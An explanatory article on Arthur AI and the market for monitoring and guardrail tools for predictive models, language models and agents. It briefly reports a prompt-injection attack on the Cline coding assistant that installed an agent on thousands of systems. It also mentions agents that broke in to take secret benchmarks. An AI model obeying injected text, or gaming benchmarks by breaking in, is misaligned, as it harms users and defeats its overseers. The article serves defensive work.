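# Arthur AI and the market for AI monitoring, guardrails and assurance

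## 2018 to 2022: Monitoring machine-learning models after release

Arthur AI is a New York company, founded in 2018, that sells software for monitoring and controlling AI systems while they are in use. Its first customers ran predictive models, which learn from past cases to estimate one thing about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay. They wanted to know whether those models still worked. Arthur now presents itself as a seller of "agent security & governance", meaning software that finds and polices AI agents, systems in which a language model takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task. The wider market is called AI assurance, which covers products and services that give evidence that an AI system works as intended and within set rules.

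A predictive model can pass every test before release and still fail a year later, even though nobody has changed it. Developers train it on past records and test it on other records from much the same time and place, so a good result shows only that the model works under the conditions in which those records were made. Conditions then change, as when a lender starts advertising to students, or when rents rise and the same salary no longer covers the same loan. The model still returns scores in the usual format and at the usual speed, without error messages, so tools that monitor servers and applications don't detect the failure. *Machine Learning Model Performance Company Arthur Raises $3.3 Million* (Baker, 2019) reports that Adam Wenchel, Arthur's co-founder and chief executive, compared his product to two such tools, New Relic and Datadog, except that it would track how well models perform.

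Such change is called drift, which is a change over time in a model's input data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. The lender's new students are drift in the inputs, while the rise in rents is drift in the relation (often called concept drift), because an identical application now carries more risk. The Covid-19 pandemic caused plenty of both. In late 2020, Wenchel told AlleyWatch, in *Arthur Raises $15M for its AI Monitoring Solution*, that the shift in consumer habits had "wreaked havoc" on models trained on older data, and he credited much of Arthur's recent growth to it. He had a product to sell, but such shifts can indeed make models less accurate.

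### How monitoring works

Model monitoring means tracking a released model's inputs, outputs and accuracy to notice when it gets worse. Each time a bank's loan model scores an applicant, for example, the bank's system sends the monitoring software a copy of the inputs (income, debts, past late payments), the prediction, the time and an identifier. The software doesn't need access to the model's internals, so Arthur could offer to monitor models on any cloud service or on a customer's own machines.

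The user then picks a reference to compare the new records with, usually the training data or data from a few weeks when the model was known to work. For each input and for the predictions, the software measures how much the values from the past day or week differ from the reference. The results are available almost immediately.

Accuracy takes longer to measure because the bank learns whether a prediction was right only when the borrower repays or defaults, perhaps a year or more later. The software then uses the identifier to match the outcome to the old prediction and calculates how often the model was right. An advertising model's predictions can be checked within seconds, since people either click or don't. The bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The product includes drift measures because they give the customer early, indirect evidence about accuracy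 during this delay.

In the last step, the software alerts the user when any measure crosses the limit the user has set for it. SiliconANGLE's *Arthur.ai raises $42M to optimize AI applications' accuracy* (2022) describes Arthur's version, which had a dashboard for tracing the extent and cause of a fault, alerts when accuracy dropped, and side-by-side comparison of model versions. Arthur said the platform could handle up to a million data operations per second. Engineers still had to decide how to respond to an alert. The cause might be a broken data feed, which needs repair, a real change in the customers, which may call for retraining, or something insignificant. Vendors increasingly preferred the word "observability" to "monitoring". Strictly, observability means recording enough about a running system to explain what it did and why, as well as whether it is working, but vendors' marketing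 in these years used the two words almost interchangeably.

### A worked example of drift

A common measure of drift in a single input is the population stability index, or PSI, which comes from credit scoring. The analyst divides the input into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin now with the share in the reference period:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

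Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three income bands, and their shares of the total move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%.

| Income band | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
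| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.241 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a bin adds to the index whether its share grows or shrinks, and the index is zero only when no share has changed. It has no upper limit. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the formula gives infinity if a bin is empty in one period. Analysts then have to merge bins or otherwise adjust the calculation.

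The 0.24 in the example counts as serious drift if the threshold is 0.2 but not if it is 0.25, and nobody derived either threshold from a statistical model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the usual thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. He saw no need to act below 0.10, advised a closer look between 0.10 and 0.25, and thought that above 0.25 the lender might have to rebuild the model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for "significant change" at 0.2. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for a statistics package, uses the same threshold for "severely different" distributions.

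Sample size matters more than the choice between 0.2 and 0.25. When nothing has shifted, the index multiplied by the number of new cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, whose average is the number of bins minus one. With ten bins and 50 borrowers, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case and found that the index reached 0.25 in nearly 24% of runs. With 200 borrowers, such false alarms almost never occurred. They also object that a moderate real shift, with a true index of 0.1, almost never crosses 0.25 in a sample of 500. This objection is weaker, because 0.1 is the bottom of Lewis's middle band and he never proposed rebuilding a model at that level.

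In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) computed a weekly PSI for one input, the number of credit inquiries, in a sample of about 52,000 loan applications. The index jumped in April 2020, but the pandemic lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week. The confidence band around the spike was so wide that it gave no good evidence of a shift, and so no good reason to rebuild a model. From May the rise was smaller but lasted, and the band stayed above zero, which they interpreted as real drift. Their bands are probably too narrow, because the formula includes the noise in the logarithm but omits the noise in the difference that multiplies it, so the persistence over many weeks is better evidence. They advise treating an alert as a hypothesis.

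Even a precise PSI does not show that accuracy has fallen, because the formula uses neither the model's errors nor the true outcomes. In the example with three income bands, suppose the model misjudges 5% of low-income applicants, 10% of the middle band and 20% of the high band. When the shares move, its overall error rate rises from 9.5% to 12.5%. If those error rates are reversed, so that the model does best on high incomes, the same shift, with the same PSI of 0.24, lowers the overall error rate from 14% to 11%. If rents rise while the mix of applicants stays the same, the PSI for income is zero, even though the model may be failing badly. Minitab therefore tells users to check the effect on performance separately and to consider adjusting the thresholds based on the results.

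### Bias checks and explanations

A model can also treat one group worse than another even when its overall accuracy is high. A bias check splits the logged predictions by group, such as men and women, and compares the groups' approval or error rates. Cankurt's product review *Arthur AI* (2026) describes Arthur's checks as comparing subgroups even when the model never receives the group as an input. The user sets a limit on the gap and gets an alert when the model exceeds it. But the check still requires data on who belongs to which group, which many companies avoid collecting or remove for privacy.

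Software can only measure the gap between two groups' scores. Whether a lender may accept that gap is a legal and managerial question. In the loan data that Burakov and Sudjianto used, for example, pensioners made up 29.7% of female applicants and 15.0% of male ones, so any model that uses type of income will score the sexes differently. By 2022 Arthur wanted to do more than measure such gaps. Wenchel told TechCrunch that the company had developed ways to adjust a model's outputs automatically until they met whatever fairness limits the customer chose.

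Companies also need to explain single predictions, because a rejected applicant or a regulator may ask the reason for a decision. Arthur used two standard methods, LIME for images and text and SHAP for tables of data, according to Cankurt. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those results. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the applicant's score among the inputs, so that low income might account for most of it and a short credit history for the rest. Both methods describe the model, but people easily read more into them. If the software reports that blood pressure raised a patient's risk score, that explains the score but not why the patient's blood pressure is high.

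### Arthur's founding and funding

Wenchel sold his first start-up, which applied machine learning to cybersecurity, to the bank Capital One, where he ran the AI centre. According to Index Ventures, Arthur's lead investor in 2020, Wenchel's team there built an internal system to monitor the bank's models, including those that judged creditworthiness, for bias and other failures. He later said that he could not find a product on the market that did this. He started Arthur with John Dickerson, a machine-learning professor at the University of Maryland, where Wenchel headed an advisory board.

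Sources differ on who else counts as a founder. In Homebrew's *Arthur.ai* (2019) and Work-Bench's *Bringing Trust and Transparency To ML*, also from 2019, two seed investors named Wenchel, Dickerson, Priscilla Alexander and Liz O'Sullivan. Alexander had led AI projects with Wenchel at Capital One and ran engineering. O'Sullivan, an advocate of responsible AI who had worked in computer vision sales, ran the commercial side. A press release from Arthur (2020) listed Keegan Hines, another Capital One colleague, instead of Alexander. Wenchel gave the same list in Arthur's *We've Just Raised Our Series A, and the Journey is Just Beginning*, but also mentioned a "founding team of five", and an early leadership list from the FinTech Innovation Lab has all five names. Most likely the five worked together from early on and the company used the title of co-founder inconsistently.

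The company funded itself for six months and was, Wenchel said, "accidentally profitable". It launched publicly in December 2019 with ten employees. *AI Monitoring Platform Arthur Launches With $3.3M in Seed Funding* (Glover, 2019) quotes him calling it "an AI monitoring and explainability company", whose customers would know that their models were not performing badly or showing bias. By the end of 2020 the product combined performance monitoring, bias detection, custom alerts and explanations of single predictions in one dashboard. It reported problems to people, but Arthur did not offer guardrails, which can block an output before a user sees it, until it turned to language models in 2023. Work-Bench, an investor, called Arthur the first platform of its kind, but the claim is doubtful because Fiddler, a direct rival, had announced $10.2 million in funding three months before Arthur's launch.

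| Round | Announced | Amount | Led by | Staff at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (first outside money) | December 2019 | $3.3 million | Work-Bench, Index Ventures | 10 |
| Series A | December 2020 | $15 million | Index Ventures | 17 |
| Series B | September 2022 | $42 million | Acrew Capital, Greycroft | 55 |

These add up to $60.3 million, which is the best figure and matches the total in AlleyWatch's *Arthur Raises $42M to Ensure Enterprises are Using AI Models*, published alongside an interview with Wenchel. *Arthur Raises $42M to Advance Its AI Performance Tech* (Bowden, 2022) gives the company's own figure of "more than $60 million". Cankurt gives $63 million, and the jobs directory Simplify gives $63.6 million. Simplify's figure exceeds $60.3 million by exactly the size of the seed round, so the directory probably counted that round twice.

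In Arthur's *Making AI Work for Even More People*, Wenchel called the Series B the largest investment ever in a machine-learning observability platform. It was larger than the biggest rounds its nearest competitors had announced, $38 million for Arize earlier the same month and $32 million for Fiddler in 2021, though a record means less in such a young and narrow category. He also reported average growth of 58% per quarter over the past year, but the announcement gave no revenue in dollars, so the size of the business is unknown. Money had become harder to raise since 2020. Wenchel told TechCrunch that he had to meet a dozen investors to get his offers, whereas in 2020 investors had been calling him.

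### The early rivals

Fiddler emphasised explanation, calling its product an "Explainable AI Engine". Krishna Gade, who had managed engineers at Facebook, and Amit Paka, from Samsung, founded the company in October 2018 (SiliconANGLE, *Fiddler Labs raises $10.2M to develop its artificial intelligence engine*, 2019). At Facebook, Gade had built tools that helped developers understand why the News Feed recommended particular posts. *Why investors are backing this former Facebook manager's 'explainable A.I.' startup* (Vanian, 2021) describes how Fiddler's commercial product tested a loan model. It repeatedly changed an applicant's salary or other financial details and logged the model's prediction each time. Gade conceded that predictions often remained hard to explain, and that anonymised data made it difficult to test for effects on, for example, people of different races.

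Arize aimed its product at engineers who already know that something is wrong and have to find it. Pulse 2.0's *ML Observability Company Arize AI Raises $19 Million* describes the problem as a lack of tools to see how and why models behave as they do, and SiliconANGLE in 2022 called Arize's product a platform for troubleshooting. These engineers need to find which slice of the data the errors come from, such as one region, one type of device, or one input that has started to arrive empty. Arize, Arthur and Fiddler differed more in emphasis and target customers than in what their software could do. Arize promised tools that "monitor, troubleshoot, explain, and provide guardrails on AI", Arthur offered explanations from the start, and Fiddler added drift monitoring with PSI, as its *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)* shows.

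WhyLabs, which came out of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2020 with $4 million, took a different technical approach. Its founders were Maria Karaivanova and three veterans of Amazon's machine-learning work, Alessya Visnjic, Sam Gracie and Andy Dang. Its free library, whylogs, runs where the customer's data sits and produces what VentureBeat calls statistical summaries or "fingerprints" of it. Each profile records the distribution of each input, the number of missing values and similar properties, according to the library's description on Scaladex, an index of software packages. Only the profile has to go to the monitoring service, so a hospital could have an outside company watch for drift without handing over patient records. This can work because a calculation like the PSI example above needs only the share of cases in each bin. The drawback is that nobody can use a profile to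 find out why the model scored a particular patient as it did. The company sold long-term storage and visualisation on top of the free library, and some customers used only the free part, as BigDATAwire (2022) reported.

Robust Intelligence prioritized testing and resistance to attack. Its software fed a model altered or hostile inputs, including before release, and recorded where its predictions failed. Such tests can expose a weakness before it affects customers, but they cover only the changes that testers anticipated, which often excludes the drift that monitoring is meant to detect.

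Credo AI sold AI governance software to the people responsible for compliance. Such software lists an organisation's AI systems, assesses their risks and records compliance with policies and laws. A monitoring product might show that a loan model's approval gap between men and women has widened to eight percentage points. Governance software would record that the limit is five, which manager is responsible and what that manager did about the gap. The two kinds of product had different buyers in 2022. By November 2026, Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a buyer's guide to AI governance, listed Credo AI, Fiddler and Arthur together.

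## 2023 to 2024: From monitoring to guardrails for language models

Monitoring methods designed for loan scores work poorly for large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which write text in reply to text. Drift measures like PSI need values that analysts can sort into bins, but customers and models can phrase the same question or answer in countless ways. Accuracy is even harder to measure, because most chatbot replies are not followed by an event, like a loan's repayment, that shows whether the answer was right, and a request to summarise a contract has many acceptable answers.

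The older method was also too slow for chatbots. The health insurer Humana used Arthur to check models that pick out patients for early treatment. In Fast Company Middle East's *Hallucinations, data leaks, toxic language*, Wenchel said that such a model's mistake is discovered months later, when a patient it missed ends up in hospital, and that the case then helps to improve the model. But a chatbot that reveals one customer's address to another does the damage in a single reply, before any weekly report could flag it. Vendors therefore began to sell guardrails, which are checks between a user and a language model that can block or change an input or output.

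Arthur began work on Arthur Shield as soon as ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and announced it on 4 May 2023, at first only for selected customers. Arthur (2023) called Shield "the first firewall for large language models". That claim is doubtful. VentureBeat's *Is it time to shield AI with a firewall* pointed out that the chip maker Nvidia had recently announced NeMo Guardrails, which addressed some of the same risks. Wenchel replied that guardrails were more for developers, while Shield helped organisations prevent real attacks. The difference was small in practice, because a company also needed developers to connect Shield to its application.

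### One request, step by step

Suppose a shopper asks a clothing shop's chatbot how many days she has to return a T-shirt. The shop's application first sends her question to the guardrail, which runs the input checks the shop has switched on. In Shield, these could include a classifier for prompt injection (text placed in a model's input to make it depart from its instructions), a search for personal data such as card numbers, a toxicity score and a list of forbidden words. Each check returns a pass or a fail. Arthur's *Rules Overview Guide* notes that blocking a bad prompt here also saves the cost of a model call.

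If the question passes, the application adds its own instructions and some passages from the shop's returns policy, and the language model writes a reply. The application sends the reply and the passages back to the guardrail, which repeats the toxicity and personal-data checks because a harmless question can still get a bad answer. The guardrail also checks for claims that the returns policy doesn't support.

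The application then blocks the reply, edits it or shows it to the shopper. Shield did not block anything by default, although Arthur's announcement credited it with "detecting and then blocking" risks. In its quickstart guide, Arthur told developers to write the code that acts on a detected risk. That code could show a standard refusal, for example, or log a warning and let the conversation continue. Arthur still describes its product as "validate-only". The product can report that a reply contains a social security number and give the exact characters, but the application has to remove them.

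Developers also have to decide what happens when a check fails to run. Arthur's *Rule Configuration Guide* lists separate results for a check that lacked the documents it needed, one that hit an error and one whose model was still loading. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the monitoring vendor Splunk, recommends blocking traffic when a safety-critical check, such as the removal of personal data, is down, and letting it through when the unavailable check only adjusts tone.

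### How Shield checked for hallucination

Wenchel called hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false or unsupported, the "hardest problem, for sure". Shield compared the model's reply with the passages that the application had supplied, because it could not look up every fact. It could therefore treat a true statement as a hallucination if the passages didn't support it, or accept an error copied from an outdated returns policy among them.

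Arthur's *Hallucination*, from Shield's documentation, describes the method. The software split the reply into chunks of text, and a classifier trained by Arthur picked out the chunks that made a claim. A second language model then compared each claim with the passages. If it found one claim unsupported, the whole reply failed. Arthur's current product works the same way, and the newer edition of *Hallucination* gives an example based on a shop's returns policy. The claim that customers can return unworn items within 30 days passes, but the claim that they can return sale items within 90 days fails because the policy makes sale items final. The classifier does not pass "Let me know if you have any other questions!" to the second model, because it makes no claim.

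Arthur tested the method on 50 replies from each of two datasets. One contained biographies written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The other contained answers to questions compiled by the software company Databricks, and Arthur had added errors to these answers. The table compares two of the five OpenAI models that Arthur tried as the judge. Arthur reported total cost and time, which are divided here by 50 to give figures per reply.

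| Dataset | Judge | Unsupported claims it found | Flagged claims that were truly unsupported | Cost per reply | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-4 (January 2024) | 90% | 88% | 10.9 cents | 11.2 s |
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 56% | 86% | 0.4 cents | 2.9 s |
| Questions | GPT-4 (January 2024) | 69% | 97% | 1.6 cents | 3.5 s |
| Questions | GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 71% | 79% | 0.1 cents | 1.6 s |

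The more expensive judge was much better on the biographies. On the questions, it found no more errors than the cheaper one but raised far fewer false alarms. Arthur also reported results for whole replies, where GPT-4 scored 100% on the biographies, but this is less impressive than it looks. None of the five judges, including the weakest, raised a false alarm on those biographies, probably because nearly every one contained an error and could hardly be flagged wrongly. Arthur still publishes these figures for its current product, but the judges date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the price or performance a customer would get with a newer model.

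### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even an accurate guardrail can block more harmless requests than attacks, because attacks are rare. For example, if 100 of 100,000 requests are attacks, a guardrail that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other requests will miss five attacks and block 95. It will also block 999 harmless requests (1% of 99,900), so under 9% of its blocks will be correct.

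| Guardrail (illustrative) | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 0 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 20 | about 100 | 44% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes the blocks about five times as reliable, while perfect detection barely improves their reliability. But the third guardrail misses 20 attacks instead of five. Most classifiers produce a score, and the buyer balances false alarms against missed attacks by choosing the score at which the guardrail acts. A bank whose chatbot can open customer records might accept 999 annoyed customers to stop 15 more attacks, but a shop whose chatbot only quotes a returns policy probably wouldn't.

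False alarms also add up across checks. Five independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag almost 5%. In *Prompt injection*, the internet security company Cloudflare therefore advises customers to first log suspicious prompts without blocking them, review the flagged prompts, and adjust the threshold before blocking anyone.

This problem tends not to show up in vendors' tests because they contain so many attacks. If half of the 100,000 requests were attacks, 99% of the requests blocked by the first guardrail in the table would be attacks.

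### What is known about detection rates

Arthur's *Prompt Injection* reports a test of a classifier on 38 prompts, 20 of them attacks. The classifier caught 15 of the attacks and flagged none of the 18 harmless prompts. Eighteen harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 15% of harmless prompts would still flag none of 18 about one time in twenty. At a 15% false-alarm rate, the guardrail in the example would block nearly 15,000 harmless requests.

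It is also unclear which classifier Arthur tested. The current product uses an open-source model from the security company ProtectAI, but the same scores appear in the older edition of Arthur's *Prompt Injection*, which describes a model Arthur trained itself. Two different models could match on all 38 prompts, but Arthur more likely reused the old scores.

Nobody outside the company appears to have published detection or false-alarm rates for Arthur's guardrails. Results for a comparable open-source classifier, from the German company deepset, vary widely with the test. It caught 88% of the attacks in one collection, but wrongly flagged 71% of the harmless prompts in another, which were chosen because they contain words typical of attacks. It did almost perfectly on deepset's own data, which was probably in its training data. Some of Arthur's 38 prompts also come from deepset. A customer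 learns more from running a classifier on a few thousand of its own ordinary requests than from any of these scores.

### Delay and cost

Every check makes the user wait, some much longer than others. In the sample outputs in Arthur's guide, which are illustrative rather than measured, a keyword search takes 1 millisecond, the injection classifier 44 milliseconds and the personal-data check 85 milliseconds. The hallucination check takes 1.4 to 1.8 seconds because it calls a language model, and it can't finish until the reply is complete. Splunk advises running the fastest and cheapest checks first and the expensive ones only when needed.

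Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, independently measured the delay for a different product, a guardrail model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3Guard added between 1 and 1.5 seconds to each request. Arora also questions whether companies need guardrails when modern language models already have safety training. This objection is reasonable for general toxicity checks, which largely repeat that training. It is weaker for checks on a company's own rules, because safety training can't teach a model, for example, that a particular shop doesn't accept returns of sale items.

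### The rivals' guardrails

Fiddler tried to remove the delay by training small language models that each do one scoring job. It first called them Trust Models and now calls them Centor models. They cover safety, personal data and faithfulness, Fiddler's term for whether a reply sticks to the supplied documents. Fiddler puts the delay at under 80 milliseconds, or under 100 in its *Guardrails FAQ*. Either would be far quicker than Arthur's hallucination check. However, a small specialised model may miss errors that a large one would catch, and the speed figures don't measure this. The models run inside the customer's own systems, so customers don't have to send their conversations to Fiddler.

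WhyLabs extended its whylogs approach to language models with LangKit, a free toolkit that turns each prompt and reply into numbers measuring qualities such as readability, sentiment, toxicity and how closely the reply relates to the prompt. Whylogs can summarise those numbers like any other data, which makes it possible to monitor free text for drift. LangKit also scores how similar a prompt is to known attacks, according to WhyLabs' *LangKit API*. The quality of that score depends on the collection of attacks used for comparison. VentureBeat's *WhyLabs launches LangKit to make large language models safe and responsible* adds that developers could also use the scores to check individual prompts and replies.

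Robust Intelligence sold an AI Firewall, which checked prompts and replies while an application was running. Weaknesses that the company's stress tests exposed before release could guide what the firewall looked for.

### Evaluation and Arthur Bench

A guardrail checks one reply at a time, but a company also has to choose a model and write instructions for it before it has any users. This requires evaluation, which means scoring a model's or agent's outputs against set criteria, before or after release. Arthur released a free, open-source evaluation tool, Arthur Bench, on 17 August 2023. It suggested using the tool to test, for instance, whether a cheaper model would answer routine customer queries just as well.

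The user gives Bench a list of test questions, the answers from each model and a scoring method. Arthur's *Scoring* describes ten such methods. Four compare the output with a reference answer, and one runs generated code against tests. The other five need neither, so they suit tasks without a single correct answer. Three of these measure only style (readability, specificity or hedging), and two use a language model to check whether the supplied documents support the answer.

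The scoring method can determine the result. In the sample code that Ecosyste.ms' *arthur-ai/bench* reproduces, one question asks for the opposite of "down", and the reference answer is "up". The model's answer, "up is the opposite of down", is correct, but the exact-match method gives it zero. A language-model judge would probably accept it, but would cost more and make errors of its own.

Arthur promised to keep adding features to Bench. But as of September 2025, the public code had not changed since May 2024, nine months after the launch, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

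Arize had released its own free evaluation tool, Phoenix, earlier in 2023, and it became central to the company's business with language models. In October 2023 Arize added a library of ready-made evaluations and support for traces. A trace is a step-by-step record of one agent run, including model calls, tool calls and retrieved documents. If the shop's chatbot gives a wrong answer about returns, the trace may show that the search step fetched last year's policy, which the model then summarised correctly. APMdigest's *Arize Introduces Open Source LLM Evals Library* notes that developers could do all this on their own machines before release. Phoenix continued Arize's earlier focus on engineers looking for faults, whereas Shield was for companies that wanted to stop bad replies from reaching anyone.

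### From Shield to the open-source Arthur Engine

Arthur later combined monitoring, evaluation and guardrails in one product, the Arthur Engine, and made it open source on 31 March 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Arthur Engine is like a fire alarm for your AI models*). The Engine replaced Shield and also covers predictive models. Arthur called it the first open-source engine for real-time AI evaluation. That claim depends heavily on "real-time", since Phoenix and LangKit had already been open source for well over a year.

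The Engine runs on the customer's own systems, and Arthur promised "no external access, no data leaks". The injection classifier runs entirely inside the Engine. But the hallucination check sends text to whichever language model the customer has connected, as does the check for sensitive data that the customer has defined by example. If an outside company hosts that model, the text leaves the customer's systems. Arthur gave the Engine away and kept a paid platform for companies that need to track many models across several teams.

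## 2025 to 2026: Arthur's move to AI agents, and its customers and partners

The Arthur Engine's guardrails check one prompt or one reply at a time, which is enough for a chatbot that only answers questions. An AI agent might read an email, look up the customer's account, issue a refund and write back, all from one instruction. Errors accumulate over these steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time, and nothing catches its mistakes, it completes the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time. Tools also make errors more serious, because an agent that misreads the returns policy can wrongly issue a refund, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

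Companies often don't know which agents they have. An employee can start one on a laptop or in a cloud account without telling the security team, and an attacker can install one without the owner's consent. Krebs on Security (2026) reported an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with a prompt injection and ended with OpenClaw installed on thousands of systems with full system access. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a person's own machine and can control other applications.

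In August 2026, Wenchel and the hosts of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution sorted agent failures into ordinary mistakes, attacks such as prompt injection, and "rogue" behaviour, in which an agent pursues its task in ways nobody intended. In one research example, agents that had a long time to improve their benchmark results broke in and took the secret benchmarks. According to Arthur's *Trusting Production AI Agents* (2026), ordinary mistakes are declining, attacks are a small and steady share, and rogue behaviour is growing fast. Arthur gave no counts and sells a remedy for rogue behaviour, so these trends are at best an informed impression.

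### Following one agent run through a trace

The most detailed public example of Arthur's agent monitoring comes from Upsolve, a start-up whose agent answers questions about a company's data. In Arthur's *From Idea to Impact*, the sample question is which Olympic athlete won the most medals. The agent should return a database query, a bar chart of athletes and their medals, and the answer "Michael Phelps". A trace divides such a run into spans. Each span covers one step, such as a search for documents or a call to a tool or model, according to Fiddler AI's *How To Detect When A Financial AI Agent Is Behaving Anomalously*. A simplified trace of the Olympic question might look like this:

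| Span | What the trace records | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Descriptions of the database tables | The description is out of date |
| Model call | The prompt, the query written, tokens used, time taken | The query counts only gold medals |
| Tool call | The query as run and the rows returned | The database returned only some of the rows |
| Model call | The chart | The chart has the wrong labels |
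| Model call | The final answer | The answer contradicts the rows |

If the query counted only gold medals, the chart would show 23 medals for Phelps instead of 28. The final answer would still be right because he has also won the most golds, so a check on the answer alone would pass the run. Upsolve's set-up would catch the error because a language model scores the query, the chart and the answer separately, each as 0 or 1. This run should score 0, 0 and 1. An engineer reading the spans in order would find the first fault in the model call that wrote the query, or one step earlier if the table description had left out silver and bronze.

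Upsolve's engineers saved questions with their correct outputs in a "gold standard" dataset. Before they change the agent, they replay the whole dataset on the new version and look for unexpected differences. Arthur says its software quickly flagged a serious fault when Upsolve switched to OpenAI's GPT-5, before customers noticed. Arthur published no before-and-after scores, so the size of the fault is unknown. Replays cover only saved questions, so Arthur also offers continuous evaluation, which scores live traces as they come in. However, live questions rarely come with a correct answer to compare against.

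When the news company Axios built its own evaluation tool, its data scientist Shreye Saxena realised that judging every language-model call would double the token cost, and wanted to check a sample instead (Segner, in *How Axios Is Delivering Reliable AI with Agent Observability*). Arthur estimates that oversight takes perhaps 5 to 10% of the budget for many applications, but says it can cost nearly as much as the main processing when mistakes are expensive or the work uses many tokens.

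### Finding agents and setting rules for them

Arthur's platform began accepting agent traces in July 2025, and its Engine gained agent monitoring in August. On 17 December 2025 the company launched Agent Discovery and Governance. In *The Agent Explosion is Here*, Wenchel (2025) called it the industry's first such platform and promised that it would scan "all your compute environments" and catalogue agents as they appeared, whether the customer had built or bought them.

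By August 2026, Arthur said it found agents in three ways: by looking on laptops, by querying the customer's Google Cloud and AWS accounts, and by reading network traffic and application records through the customer's SIEM, a system that collects a company's security logs. The results go into one inventory, in which each agent should have an owner, suitable rules and guardrails.

At launch, discovery probably covered less than Wenchel promised. *May 2026 Release Notes* (Nader, 2026) mentions only Google Cloud in connection with discovery, and the February notes describe automatic trace collection only from Google's Cloud Run service. Discovery also depends on access, so an agent on an employee's own computer, or in a cloud account the company hasn't connected, can go undetected.

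In November 2026 Arthur's website also advertised a scanner called Deckard with the line "Scan for Rogue AI Agents", but did not explain how it works. Such a scan may not need much new software. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw Scanner* describes a free script that searches records already collected by security products such as CrowdStrike or Microsoft Defender. The script looks for behaviour typical of OpenClaw and lists the devices and users involved, without installing anything on the devices or sending data out. It finds only this one kind of agent. To be worth paying for, a product would have to find many kinds and help customers deal with them.

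Users of Arthur's platform can register a newly found agent or mute it for 7 to 365 days, so an unregistered agent could run for a year without a reminder. Administrators also assign policies, and the platform checks compliance every 24 hours. Arthur calls this enforcement, but Nader describes policies made of alert rules and attestations, in which someone confirms that a requirement has been met. People still have to stop the agent themselves. Guardrails can act within a single run, but the Engine's checks rely on the customer's own application to block anything. Arthur also fixed a metric for policy violations that had shown 1.0 whatever the true count.

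### Alerts on unusual behaviour, and cheaper models

Arthur's "Agent Behavioral Analytics" applies drift detection to agents' behaviour. It monitors a customer's AI applications and alerts staff when the applications depart from their normal behaviour. Sample alerts on Arthur's November 2026 home page, *Secure and Govern Every Agent*, include an odd sequence of tool calls and a sudden rise in outgoing data.

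As with PSI, the result depends on the baseline. In its guidance on running agents, AWS recommends updating the baseline regularly. It warns that an agent's normal work changes, so a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. But regular updates can also make a gradual change for the worse look normal. An agent that reads slightly more customer records each week might never trigger an alert. AWS also recommends escalating security alerts immediately, having people review odd behaviour and investigating poor performance automatically. Arthur does not appear to have published false-alarm rates for its behavioural alerts, and as with guardrails, false alarms could easily outnumber real attacks.

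Arthur also offers to cut the cost of running agents. Its software detects requests that don't need an expensive model and sends them to a cheaper one, which can be an open model on the customer's own machines. The scores and savings shown on its home page are samples, not customers' results. In August 2026 Arthur gave the example of a large online retailer whose customer service agent was popular but reached fewer than 5% of users, because running a top model for everyone would have cost too much, until smaller models made a wider release viable. Arthur did not name the retailer or say that it was a customer. This routing needs evaluation, because the buyer has to know that the cheaper model's answers are good enough.

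### From data scientists to security teams

In 2025 Arthur was still selling *The Full Lifecycle Machine Learning Monitoring Software* to "enterprise machine learning teams", promising shorter debugging. Wenchel addressed his December 2025 launch post to product managers, engineers and technology leaders. By May 2026 the platform had three new roles for governance staff, including one for people who read policies. In November 2026 the home page listed security chiefs first, then governance, audit and compliance staff, and then AI leaders and engineers.

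Arthur's sales pitch changed more than its product, much of which still consists of traces, evaluations and guardrails. The new buyers want different things from these features. An engineer reads a trace to fix a fault, while an auditor at a bank needs a complete record to show a regulator what happened. Security analysts want alerts in the tools they already use, so Arthur can send its findings to CrowdStrike Falcon, Elastic, Splunk and Datadog.

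Those four are integrations, which don't show that any of the companies uses or recommends Arthur. Wenchel compared his product to Datadog in 2019, and Arthur now supplies data to Datadog. Arthur also sends findings to CrowdStrike, which bought Fiddler, a direct rival of Arthur.

### Customers

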